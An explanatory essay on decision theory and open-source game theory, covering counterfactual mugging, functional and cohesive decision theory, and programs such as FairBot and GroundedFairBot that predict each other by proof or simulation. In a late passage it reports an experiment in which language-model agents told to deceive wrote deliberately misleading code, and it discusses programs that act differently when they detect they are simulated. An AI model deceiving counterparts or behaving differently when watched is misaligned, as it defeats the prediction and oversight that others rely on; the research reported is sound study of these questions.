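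The excuse would be better if every theory led agents who can't bind themselves to the same bad results. Meacham shows that this isn't so by constructing cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. The cohesive expected utility of a comprehensive strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, and iu(w) is the utility that the agent initially gave to w. The term ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows CS, which can be read evidentially or causally. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act that this strategy assigns to its present problem. This is very close to the rule for choosing policies that Dai published in the same year. It requires no earlier promise and no willpower, so it applies to Nesov's agent, which hears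 of the game too late to promise anything.

Several people asked Meacham why agents should follow their initial beliefs when they have better ones now. Meacham replies that a strategy chosen by initial beliefs still responds to current ones, because the act it prescribes depends on the agent's decision problem, which includes those current beliefs. And if the objection is that reasonable agents maximise expected utility by their current beliefs, it assumes that the standard theory is right. Meacham would instead choose between the theories by seeing which gives the intuitively correct answers. This is a fair reply, but it can't settle whether to pay in counterfactual mugging, where people's intuitions conflict.

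Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests testing decision theories as a pharmacologist tests drugs, and traces the dispute over Newcomb's problem to a disagreement about what the experiment should vary. If it varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes earns an extra $1,000. If it varies the theory that agents follow, those whose theory tells them to take one box end up richer. In counterfactual mugging, varying the theory isn't enough to make paying the successful choice, because the result also depends on when the trial begins. If it begins before the toss, agents whose theory tells them to pay come out $4,950 ahead on average. If it includes only agents who already know they lost the toss, those who pay come out $100 behind.

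### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers who study plans distinguish two ways to plan when you will later want something different. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later stage, rules out any plan she would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. A resolute chooser picks the plan that is best overall and carries it out, even if she would later prefer to do something else.

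One of Meacham's examples is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. A sophisticated chooser stays at home, while a resolute one goes and doesn't drink. Under cohesive theory she should also go, because going and not drinking is the best strategy if she follows it, even though she will probably fail to. Meacham accepts this as a counterintuitive consequence of the theory.

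Suppose a sophisticated chooser hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss and reasons backwards. If the coin landed against her and the Predictor asked for $100, she would be comparing a loss of $100 with no loss, so she would refuse. The Predictor will foresee this, so the game is worth nothing to her. If someone offered her an enforceable contract that made her pay, she would buy it at any price below $4,950. Without such a contract, she refuses when the coin lands against her, as she expected.

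Before the toss she would have liked her later self to make that payment, but afterwards she would rather not, because she has stopped counting the reward branch. She isn't contradicting herself, because she values money just as she did before, has revised her beliefs in the ordinary way, and never adopted a plan that she then dropped. She does earn less on average than someone who can be resolute.

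Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent can be resolute, since a resolute chooser must act against her current preferences. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines two defences. One is that it can be rational not to reopen a question you have settled. The other evaluates ways of deliberating first, then holds that it is rational to act on a beneficial one even against your preferences. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, argues that an agent that has bound itself to take one box no longer decides anything when the boxes arrive, but carries out a plan much as an automaton would. On this view, a rational agent might end up taking one box but could not rationally decide to.

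Nesov's version is also awkward for resolute choice, the view that an agent should keep to the plans she has made. Edward McClennen, who defended this view in a 1990 book, can explain why someone who planned to pay should do so, but Nesov's agent made no plan. To cover her case, a theory must, like Meacham's, give a plan an agent would have made the same authority as one she did make.

### A version in which payers always gain

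Chris Leong and Vladimir Slepnev independently devised a variant that doesn't leave the payer out of pocket. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the Predictor asks you for $100 however the coin lands. On heads, it then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. With a perfect Predictor, the four policies give these results:

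| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the coin lands heads, your $10,000 depends on what you would have done on tails. If you treat that as fixed, refusing to pay saves you $100. The same reasoning applies on tails. An agent that reasons this way gets nothing whichever side comes up, while one that always pays is certain of $9,900. Slepnev couldn't think of a case in which an agent that ignores its counterfactual selves is certain to do better. No such case exists among games whose payoffs depend only on the agent's policy in the game itself. If one policy beats another in every branch, it also has the higher average, so an agent that maximises the average will never choose the worse one.

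The variant is two counterfactual muggings played at once, where the coin result that leads to the request for payment in one leads to the reward in the other. Each is worth $4,950 on average to an agent that pays, which gives the total of $9,900. The gain is certain because the $10,000 from one game always covers the $100 lost in the other. Nesov's problem has no second game to cover the loss.

A critic of Leong's argument pointed out that you can pay in the variant for purely selfish reasons. You are probably much the same person on heads as on tails, so your choice on heads is good evidence of what you would have done on tails. If paying on heads raises the probability that you would have paid on tails by c, then paying is better in the branch you are in when c × $10,000 is more than $100, so any c above one percentage point is enough. An evidential agent can therefore pay after updating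 on the coin, without caring about any counterfactual self. It still refuses in Nesov's problem, where the correlation can't bring it any money.

Leong agreed that paying in the variant doesn't commit anyone to paying in the original. He suggested weakening the link between the two choices by asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. An agent that always pays would then get $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. But the critic had argued that putting two copies of an agent in differently coloured rooms wouldn't be expected to change their choices. Asking them for different amounts may not change their choices either.

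The variant counts against the principle that what you would have done in a branch that never happened cannot matter to you now. A weaker principle survives, that such behaviour matters only when it affects what you will receive in the branch you are in. Under this principle, you should pay in the variant and refuse in the original. Evidential decision theory already recommends this, so the position is not the unprincipled compromise that Leong suspected any intermediate position would be.

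### Predictors that reward refusal

One reply to Nesov's post introduced No-mega, which asks for nothing. No-mega predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused. A policy of paying Omega therefore costs you $10,000 if you meet No-mega.

Suppose you will meet exactly one of them, and that p is the probability that it will be No-mega. The expected values are:

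- **Pay Omega when asked:** (1 − p) × $4,950
- **Refuse Omega when asked:** p × $10,000

Paying is better when $4,950 is more than p × $14,950, which means p is below 99/299, or about 0.33. If the two are equally likely, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000.

An updateless agent can't ignore No-mega, even when Omega is the one standing in front of it, because No-mega's reward depends on the agent's single instruction for "Omega asks me for $100". The agent therefore has to consider how likely each meeting was beforehand, and should pay only if meeting Omega was at least slightly more than twice as likely as meeting No-mega. An updateful agent can ignore No-mega, but it refuses to pay anyway.

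Defenders answer that an agent should choose a policy that suits the predictors it has reason to expect, and that No-mega is an unlikely one. No-mega reacts to what you would do for Omega, so a full description of No-mega has to include a description of Omega. On a common way of setting prior probabilities, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its probability. If No-mega's description were one bit longer than Omega's, Omega would be twice as likely, but refusing would still be worth slightly more than paying ($3,333 against $3,300). With two extra bits, paying would be worth $3,960 and refusing $2,000.

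Another answer to No-mega is that you could justify any choice in any puzzle by adding a suitable predictor. For example, someone else could add one that gives $50,000 to people who would pay Omega. Unless there is evidence for a particular predictor, their rewards should roughly cancel out. This seems right as a reply, but it leaves updateless agents unusually dependent on their prior beliefs. Unlike an ordinary agent, an updateless agent that meets Omega can't ignore the predictors that never turned up, so its behaviour may depend on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

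This also raises the question of how much knowledge an agent should set aside. If it ignores only the result of the toss, it still knows that it is dealing with Omega, and it pays. Meacham prefers to read "initial credences" as the beliefs an agent ought to have with no evidence at all, which would bring No-mega back into the calculation. Anyone who would have the agent ignore only the toss has to explain why it may use its knowledge of Omega but not of how the coin landed.

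Schwarz has a similar case called Newcomb's Revenge. You can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A demon has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, which leaves people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem with $1,000 and people who would take two with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is more far-fetched than Nozick's Predictor. A reader replied that people constantly judge whether others are trustworthy and reward those who are, while hardly anyone rewards untrustworthiness. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so those encounters may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

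### Bomb and the objections to functional decision theory

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A Predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict your choice, and would put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

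Under functional decision theory, you should take Left. If your function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would have been no bomb. A policy of taking Right loses $100 practically every time, whereas a policy of taking Left loses nothing except in one case out of 10^24, when you burn to death. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse for you than losing 10^26 dollars. Someone who thinks no sum of money could compensate for such a death can follow the theory and still take Right, but the problem would return if the harm were less terrible.

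MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you know your situation and what each option will bring, you should take the option that gives you the most. In counterfactual mugging, you also know how the coin landed and that paying will leave you $100 poorer, so anyone who accepts the principle without exception must refuse to pay.

Defenders of functional decision theory reply that its followers will almost never see the bomb. A follower burns only if the Predictor makes a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error, whereas people who take Right pay $100 nearly every time. Payers in counterfactual mugging can't give this reply, because the coin decides whether the Predictor asks, and they lose money half the time, though only $100. The bomb objection therefore depends on the size of the loss, and the counterfactual mugging objection on how often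 the loss occurs.

MacAskill also doubts that the theory recommends what its supporters want in ordinary cases of prediction. A Predictor might know only that you are Scottish and that Scots tend to take one box. She isn't running anything like your decision procedure, so on the most natural reading of the theory, a functional agent would treat her forecast as a mere correlation and take both boxes. It would also keep its $100 in counterfactual mugging if the Predictor relied on nationality.

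In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper when he refereed it for a philosophy journal. He thinks the theory gives "insane recommendations", such as refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 even when paying would save you from ruin. The theory's reason for refusing is that people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but he says you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. He accepts that this is not a proof, since neither side can establish its judgement from premises the other accepts.

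Schwarz also questions the claim that functional agents do better than causal agents. If you compare agents facing the same choice in the same situation, causal agents do better, just as an agent who refuses to pay after losing the toss keeps the $100 that a payer gives up. Functional agents can do better if you also count how their dispositions affect the situations they face. But an engineer building an agent to succeed over its lifetime would need to know its environment, which might contain someone who punishes functional agents.

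In a case called Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. The theory therefore tells him to have children, which makes him miserable. A man in his position who followed causal decision theory would have none and be happier. Functional decision theory goes wrong here by making him imagine it giving different advice to everyone who follows it, including his father, when he can decide only what he does himself.

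Schwarz's more technical worry is about how to imagine a function returning something it doesn't, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares left open. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians reason from a false assumption in order to derive an absurdity. A functional agent that reasoned this way could conclude both that refusing would leave the reward box empty and that refusing would leave it full. The agent might block some of these inferences, but then its beliefs would violate the ordinary laws of probability. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a given choice, which is at least possible.

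One commenter argued that a person who seems to be refusing blackmail may be a hypothetical version of himself, whose refusal is why the blackmailer leaves the real person alone. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

He would rather get cooperative behaviour by changing what agents care about. A causal agent with enough pride will refuse blackmail, and one that cares about the other prisoner will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that values honouring a bargain it would have made at more than $100 can pay the Predictor without any new theory of choice. But this changes the problem, because Nesov's question is about an agent that cares only about the money.

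### Commitment instead of rational choice

Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes that the two sides are answering different questions. On his reading, decision theory is about which choice is rational, while updateless and functional theories are about which commitments are worth making. Since everyone agrees that some commitments are worth making, he suggests making a general one now, the "great commitment" to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to doing. "Commitment theory" is the study of what that covers, and its practical advice is the same as functional decision theory's.

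This lets a causal or evidential theorist accept that it is good to be someone who pays without accepting that paying is rational. Schmied describes commitment theory as the study of how to make our future selves act irrationally. In his retelling of Bomb, a man who has made the great commitment sees the bomb, weeps, wishes he could take the other box, and takes Left out of loyalty to his past self. Schmied thinks people can bind themselves by such resolutions, much as they can by deciding at night to get up early, but he leaves open the empirical question of whether anyone could keep one if it meant dying.

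To accept commitment theory, defenders of updateless theories must give up the claim that paying is rational. One reader objected that this claim is the important one, and that a good account of rationality should never require people to force themselves to be irrational. Schmied prefers a different account. He offers commitment theory as common ground but thinks it ultimately fails, because a full defence of updateless theories needs claims about what exists. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to his series on the subject, he calls commitment theory the starting point for the discussion and promises to argue that the necessary metaphysical claims are true.

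The commitment reading also leaves part of Nesov's question unanswered. If you made the great commitment last year, it covers even a Predictor you had never heard of, and you should expect yourself to pay. If you first consider it after learning that the coin landed against you, adopting it for this game will cost you $100 and gain you nothing, given what you now believe. A program's author can avoid this problem by choosing the program's policy before any coin is tossed, when the reward is still possible and justifies a commitment to pay.

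## How one program can predict what another would do

A commitment to pay has value only if someone predicts it. In Nesov's problem, Omega makes the prediction by some unexplained means. Prediction between two programs is easier to explain, because one can read the other's code and work out what it would do. Nesov made this point in a 2009 LessWrong discussion. He thought it trivial to set up situations equivalent to counterfactual mugging between programs that don't run for long, since one program can prove things about what another would do and act on the conclusion.

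A Predictor of this kind needs only a few lines:

```
def predictor(agent, coin):
    if coin == "asking":
        request $100 from agent
    else:
        if agent("asked for $100") == "pay":
            give agent $10,000
```

In the reward branch, the Predictor runs the agent on a request that nobody has made and looks at the result.

In the same discussion, Nesov suggested that agents in different possible worlds could trade. Suppose a fair coin decides whether agent A or agent B comes to exist, and whichever one exists can produce either 10 units of what it values or 15 units of what the other values. Before the toss, each can expect 5 units if both would produce what they themselves value, or 7.5 if both would produce what the other values. Another reader objected that A can't benefit B in a world where B doesn't exist, and Nesov replied that people care what happens after they die.

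Dai went on to ask whether all sufficiently reflective agents, in every possible world, should join a single global trade. If so, they would need a rule for setting the terms, and Dai wondered whether it had to be so obviously fair that everyone could accept it without discussion. Even the trade between A and B works only if each can tell whether the other would have kept its side of the deal. Omega supplies that knowledge in counterfactual mugging, but programs have to get it from each other's code.

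### Games between programs

In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other programs' source code and returns an action, and these actions determine the payoffs. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a set of programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

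Letting programs read each other's code adds equilibria without removing any. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only their own program. But Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can also produce any payoffs that the players can achieve with some combination of strategies, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. In Alice and Bob's game with the $100 machines, either player can avoid any loss by keeping their money, so every achievable result in which neither loses money on average can arise in equilibrium, including mutual cooperation.

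### Comparing source text

The simplest program that sustains cooperation checks whether its opponent is a copy of itself. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, call it CliqueBot and trace it to two papers from the 1980s:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to CliqueBot's:
        return cooperate
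    return defect
```

If Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each gains $100. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets nothing at best. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

This cooperation is fragile, because two people who have the same idea but write it differently will produce programs that defect against each other. An author could add a list of approved programs, but would have to know about each one in advance. Comparing text also reveals almost nothing about what another program would do unless it is an exact copy, which would act the same way in any game.

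### Searching for a proof

A program that looks for proofs can handle programs it has not encountered before. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so statements about what a program does can be written as statements of arithmetic.

```
def DupocBot(opponent):
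    search all proofs of up to k symbols for
        "opponent cooperates with DupocBot"
    if the search finds one: return cooperate
    return defect
```

An opponent can't exploit DupocBot as long as the formal system proves only true statements. If the opponent will defect, there is no proof that it cooperates, so the search fails and DupocBot defects. When the opponent always cooperates, a proof exists, and DupocBot finds it if k is large enough.

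It is harder to see what two DupocBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and it seems just as consistent for both searches to fail. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. LaVictoire and colleagues apply it to FairBot, a version of DupocBot with no limit on proof length. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

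1. If A is provable, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. The formal system can itself verify the first three steps from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".

Both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, who helped devise the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, first proved this in 2012. With limited searches, the result holds once k is large enough. The two programs can differ and may even be written in different programming languages.

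The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P". There is a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system can prove both "if L is provable, then P" and that L is provable, so it can prove P. By the starting assumption, P is then true. So if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. The system has therefore proved L, and P follows.

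Intuition is a poor guide to how such programs behave. Unlike DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than DupocBot. The proof is the argument above with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same swap to solve the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. In the paper's formal system, swapping the two actions turns any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

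They also correct a published example about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". A 2022 paper claimed that this program would cooperate with one that always cooperates, but it defects against everyone once k is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the statement it is looking for. Finding a proof of that statement makes it defect, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that it defects, whatever its opponent does.

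Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, software that verifies proofs step by step. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. If an opponent cooperates only because its own search found nothing, DupocBot must prove that no proof of up to k symbols exists. That proof may itself need more than k symbols, so DupocBot could defect against an opponent that is cooperating.

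### Running the other program

For a large neural network, it may be impossible in practice to prove anything useful about what it will do. Running it is often much easier. The difficulty is that two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by giving the program a small chance, ε, of cooperating without looking:

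```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return cooperate
    otherwise: return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. At each level, the chain has a chance ε of stopping with "cooperate", and every level above copies that answer. The chain ends with probability 1, and both programs always cooperate. A chain takes 1/ε runs on average, which is 100 runs if ε is 0.01, although about one chain in twenty takes more than 300. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post with a Python version of the program, lists long running times among its weaknesses.

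Suppose Alice submits this program for the game with the machines, and Bob submits one that defects with probability q. Alice's program then cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)q. Bob receives $200 when it cooperates and spends $100 when his own program does, so his expected gain is

$200 × [1 − (1 − ε)q] − $100 × (1 − q) = $100 − $100 × (1 − 2ε)q

As long as ε is below one half, any defection costs him money. In exchange, Alice accepts a small loss against programs that always defect, averaging $1 a game when ε is 0.01.

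Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program instead copies the opponent's move in a simulation, so the players get some of the benefits of repetition in a game they play only once.

Programs that use proofs can also cooperate with programs that use simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines this compatibility. Suppose FairBot meets GroundedFairBot. If FairBot can prove that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates. GroundedFairBot then cooperates whether or not it copies FairBot. So if there is a proof that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate, it does cooperate. As before, Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

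With three players, the simple version may never stop, because a program that simulates both of its opponents starts two simulations, each of which may start two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if ε is below one half, the probability that the process ever stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε is 0.01. In their version, each program first draws a random number that sets how many levels of simulation it will run. It then controls the random numbers it passes to the simulated programs so that the number each of them draws is smaller than its own.

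If all the programs see the same random numbers, this design can sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and some that need coordinated randomness. Without shared random numbers it can't, because a program that defects only some of the time may cooperate in the simulations and then defect in the real game. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who would each get 10 gold pieces by cooperating. One of them can defect three-quarters of the time and expect more than 10, even if the others punish every defection they detect.

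Another of their games shows why a single simulation may not be enough. Alice has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose Alice's program runs Bob's once and sends the money if that run returns the $4. If Bob's program is greedy with probability q, independently in each run, he can expect

(1 − q) × ($2 + $4q)

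Bob's expected payment reaches $2.25 when q is one quarter, while a program that is always fair earns him only $2. If Alice's program runs Bob's twice and sends the money only if both runs are fair, his expected payment becomes (1 − q)² × ($2 + $4q). That is never more than $2, so he does best by being fair every time.

### Asking about a game nobody is playing

So far, each program has predicted its opponent's move in the game they are both playing. PrudentBot, which LaVictoire and colleagues designed to improve on FairBot, also asks about a different game:

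```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
       and a proof that opponent defects against DefectBot:
        return cooperate
    return defect
```

In the game with the machines, FairBot earns $100 by cooperating with opponents that would cooperate whatever it did, when it could earn $200 by defecting. PrudentBot finds these opponents by checking whether they would also cooperate with DefectBot, a program that always defects and isn't one of the players. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

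An opponent's payoff against PrudentBot therefore depends on what the opponent would do in a game that never takes place. To show that a program like FairBot would defect against DefectBot, PrudentBot must prove that the program's search for a proof would fail. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, so PrudentBot checks its second condition in a stronger system that also assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent.

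The same method works when a coin flip decides between the closed-source prisoner's dilemma and the open-source division of $1,000. Call these the dilemma branch and the division branch. In the division branch, each program has the other's code and can run it on the input it would have received in the dilemma branch:

```
def would_have_defected(counterpart):
    situation = the input for the closed-source dilemma
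    return counterpart(situation) == defect
```

The question has a definite answer even though nobody played the dilemma, because a deterministic program's code determines what it would return on a given input. This task is easier than the one Yudkowsky and Soares left open because only the input is hypothetical. In their problem, an agent must imagine its own function returning something other than what it does return.

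The closed-source dilemma also makes an endless chain of simulations less likely. The counterpart has no code to read in that game, so its input is just a description of the situation. Simulating the counterpart on that input won't necessarily make it simulate the program running the simulation. A loop could still occur if the counterpart chooses its move in the dilemma by predicting how the division will go.

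To predict its counterpart reliably, a program needs the counterpart's full code, including any stored data or learned weights that affect what it does. The counterpart's owner must also be unable to swap in another program after the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player could always change how their program acts without changing anything the opponent can see, every outcome of a program equilibrium in which the players don't randomise is also an equilibrium of the ordinary game. So in the prisoner's dilemma, both programs would defect.

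The counterpart must also be unable to tell the hypothetical input from a real one. Otherwise it could check whether any money is at stake, cooperate when there is none, and defect in the real dilemma. A predictor that only ran the program would then wrongly expect it to cooperate. One that also examines the code has a better chance, because it may find the check. Even with an honest counterpart, the predictor has to reconstruct an input that never existed, and a detail such as the date or the size of the stakes might change the counterpart's answer.

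Cooper and colleagues build this requirement into their design. A simulated program sees only its own random numbers, so it can't tell whether it is being simulated or how many levels of simulation are above it. The person asked for $100 is in a similar position, because they can't rule out being part of the Predictor's simulation.

Computing time is the remaining constraint. No general method can determine how every possible program will behave, and a program can't fully simulate another that has the same time allowance and uses all of it. The program that asks therefore needs a rule for runs that don't finish. Treating them as cooperation lets a counterpart hide a defection by stalling, while treating them as defection penalises some slow programs that would have cooperated. A published time limit for the dilemma, well below the time available for the division, would avoid most of these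 cases.

A counterpart may also choose at random, in which case the program can predict only the probability that it would have defected. The program can estimate that probability by running the counterpart many times with fresh random numbers. If the counterpart defects in 30 of 100 runs, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

### Language models that read and write strategies

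A language model can predict what a program will do by reading its code, without running it or proving anything about it, though the prediction is less exact. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a strategy's Python code, asked whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and then ran the strategy to check the answer.

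The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Some weaker models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step, in one case from 40.2% to 79.7%. Models made more mistakes about strategies that involve chance. These results are from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

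An accuracy of 88% is far above what counterfactual mugging requires with the usual stakes, but overall accuracy doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes cooperators from defectors. Programmers who know a model will read their code may try to fool it, and the people who wrote these 239 strategies had no reason to do that.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents, all based on the language model Kimi K2, wrote the programs. They wrote new ones in each of ten programming rounds, and each time the programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. Before rewriting its program, each agent could see its opponent's previous code and the results so far. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

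The agents told to deceive attempted exploitation most often, according to a language model that classified the programs, and only they made much use of code designed to mislead. They did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. Even so, only 9.9% of programs from the second round on showed no response to the opponent's previous program, because the agents read the code between rounds and built their response into the next program. In a single encounter they can't do this, so the program must read the opponent's code itself during the game.

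The researchers also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive type could become established, so reading code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

One neural network can make little sense of another's weights, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents each agent's policy as ordinary source code. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program that responds to it, and improves that program using the payoffs and the results of software tests. The paper reports that this works in several simple coordination games and in a grid game where agents gather food together. These tasks reward coordination, so the results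 are weaker evidence that the method would work between opponents with reason to mislead each other.

### Cooperating on partial knowledge

A program may know something about its opponent without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for the opponents it might face. A program cooperates if it assigns a high enough total probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identities. They call the required total the program's caution.

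They tested this with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 3. When programs could identify their opponents exactly, there were equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with full defection, and one in between where both cooperated with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common, and all ended in full cooperation.

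They then varied how much each program could learn about its opponent's identity from a signal. They measured this transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. The signals were based either on how similarly two programs behave or on how similar their code is.

For programs that required a probability of at least 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14 with signals about behaviour and 0.07 with signals about code. When programs required a probability of at least 0.8, the threshold with signals about behaviour rose to 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation when transparency reached the threshold, and none did below it.

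These results suggest that a program doesn't need to predict its counterpart perfectly, but the setting makes prediction easier than it might be in practice. The programs assign probabilities to eight known possibilities, while a real opponent could be running code that nobody has anticipated. DupocBot also loses its protection against exploitation when it acts on probabilities, because it may cooperate with a defector that resembles a cooperator. The results also depend on an assumption about two of the pairings that Lean did not resolve. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the simulated populations reached full cooperation at full transparency, and cooperation at partial transparency no longer followed a single threshold.

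### Revealing private information on conditions

A player may have good reason not to reveal everything about itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries close to war over territory. The first country offers a division but doesn't know how strong the second country's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it makes an offer that only a weak country would accept. If the second country is in fact strong, it rejects the offer and they fight, although both would have preferred a peaceful division that reflected its strength.

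The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would discover which of two places is its weak point, and the first country could then attack there. The first country won't target the weak point without knowing where it is, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though inspections could have proved its strength.

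DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player make its disclosure conditional on the other players' commitments. The second country can then open its bases only to an opponent that has committed to a fair division and to not exploiting the weak point. If all the players have made the agreed commitments, they share their information and carry out the plan. If one hasn't, the others share information only among themselves and act together to keep that player's payoff low.

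With these commitments, a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when it is achievable and gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others combined against it. Earlier theorems without disclosure also required that no player could gain by lying about its information. This result doesn't need that condition because players can withhold information but can't falsify it. It doesn't cover claims that nobody can check.

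In the basic proof, the players recognise each other's commitments by their exact identity, so the arrangement is as fragile as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extended Oesterheld's method to build a version in which the programs simulate each other. The programs share a source of randomness so that their simulations all stop at the same level. No player can expect to gain more than a small amount by submitting a different program.

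A program about to divide $1,000 could use the same device. Its code might contain trade secrets or the lowest offer it would accept, which its owner may not want to reveal. The program could agree to reveal how it would have played the dilemma only to a counterpart that had committed not to exploit anything else it found in the code.

None of these theorems determines how the programs should share the money. In the division branch, either program can leave the other with nothing, the proposer by offering nothing and the responder by rejecting the offer. Almost any division can therefore be a program equilibrium, including $999 for either side. A program still has to decide how much to demand, and it can base that demand on what its counterpart would have done in the dilemma.

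## Setting a demand by what the other side would have done

A LessWrong post from January 2024 proposed that a program demand half of the $1,000 if it predicts that its counterpart would have cooperated in the dilemma, and more than half if it predicts that its counterpart would have defected. The arithmetic is simplest when Alice and Bob actually play both games, one after the other.

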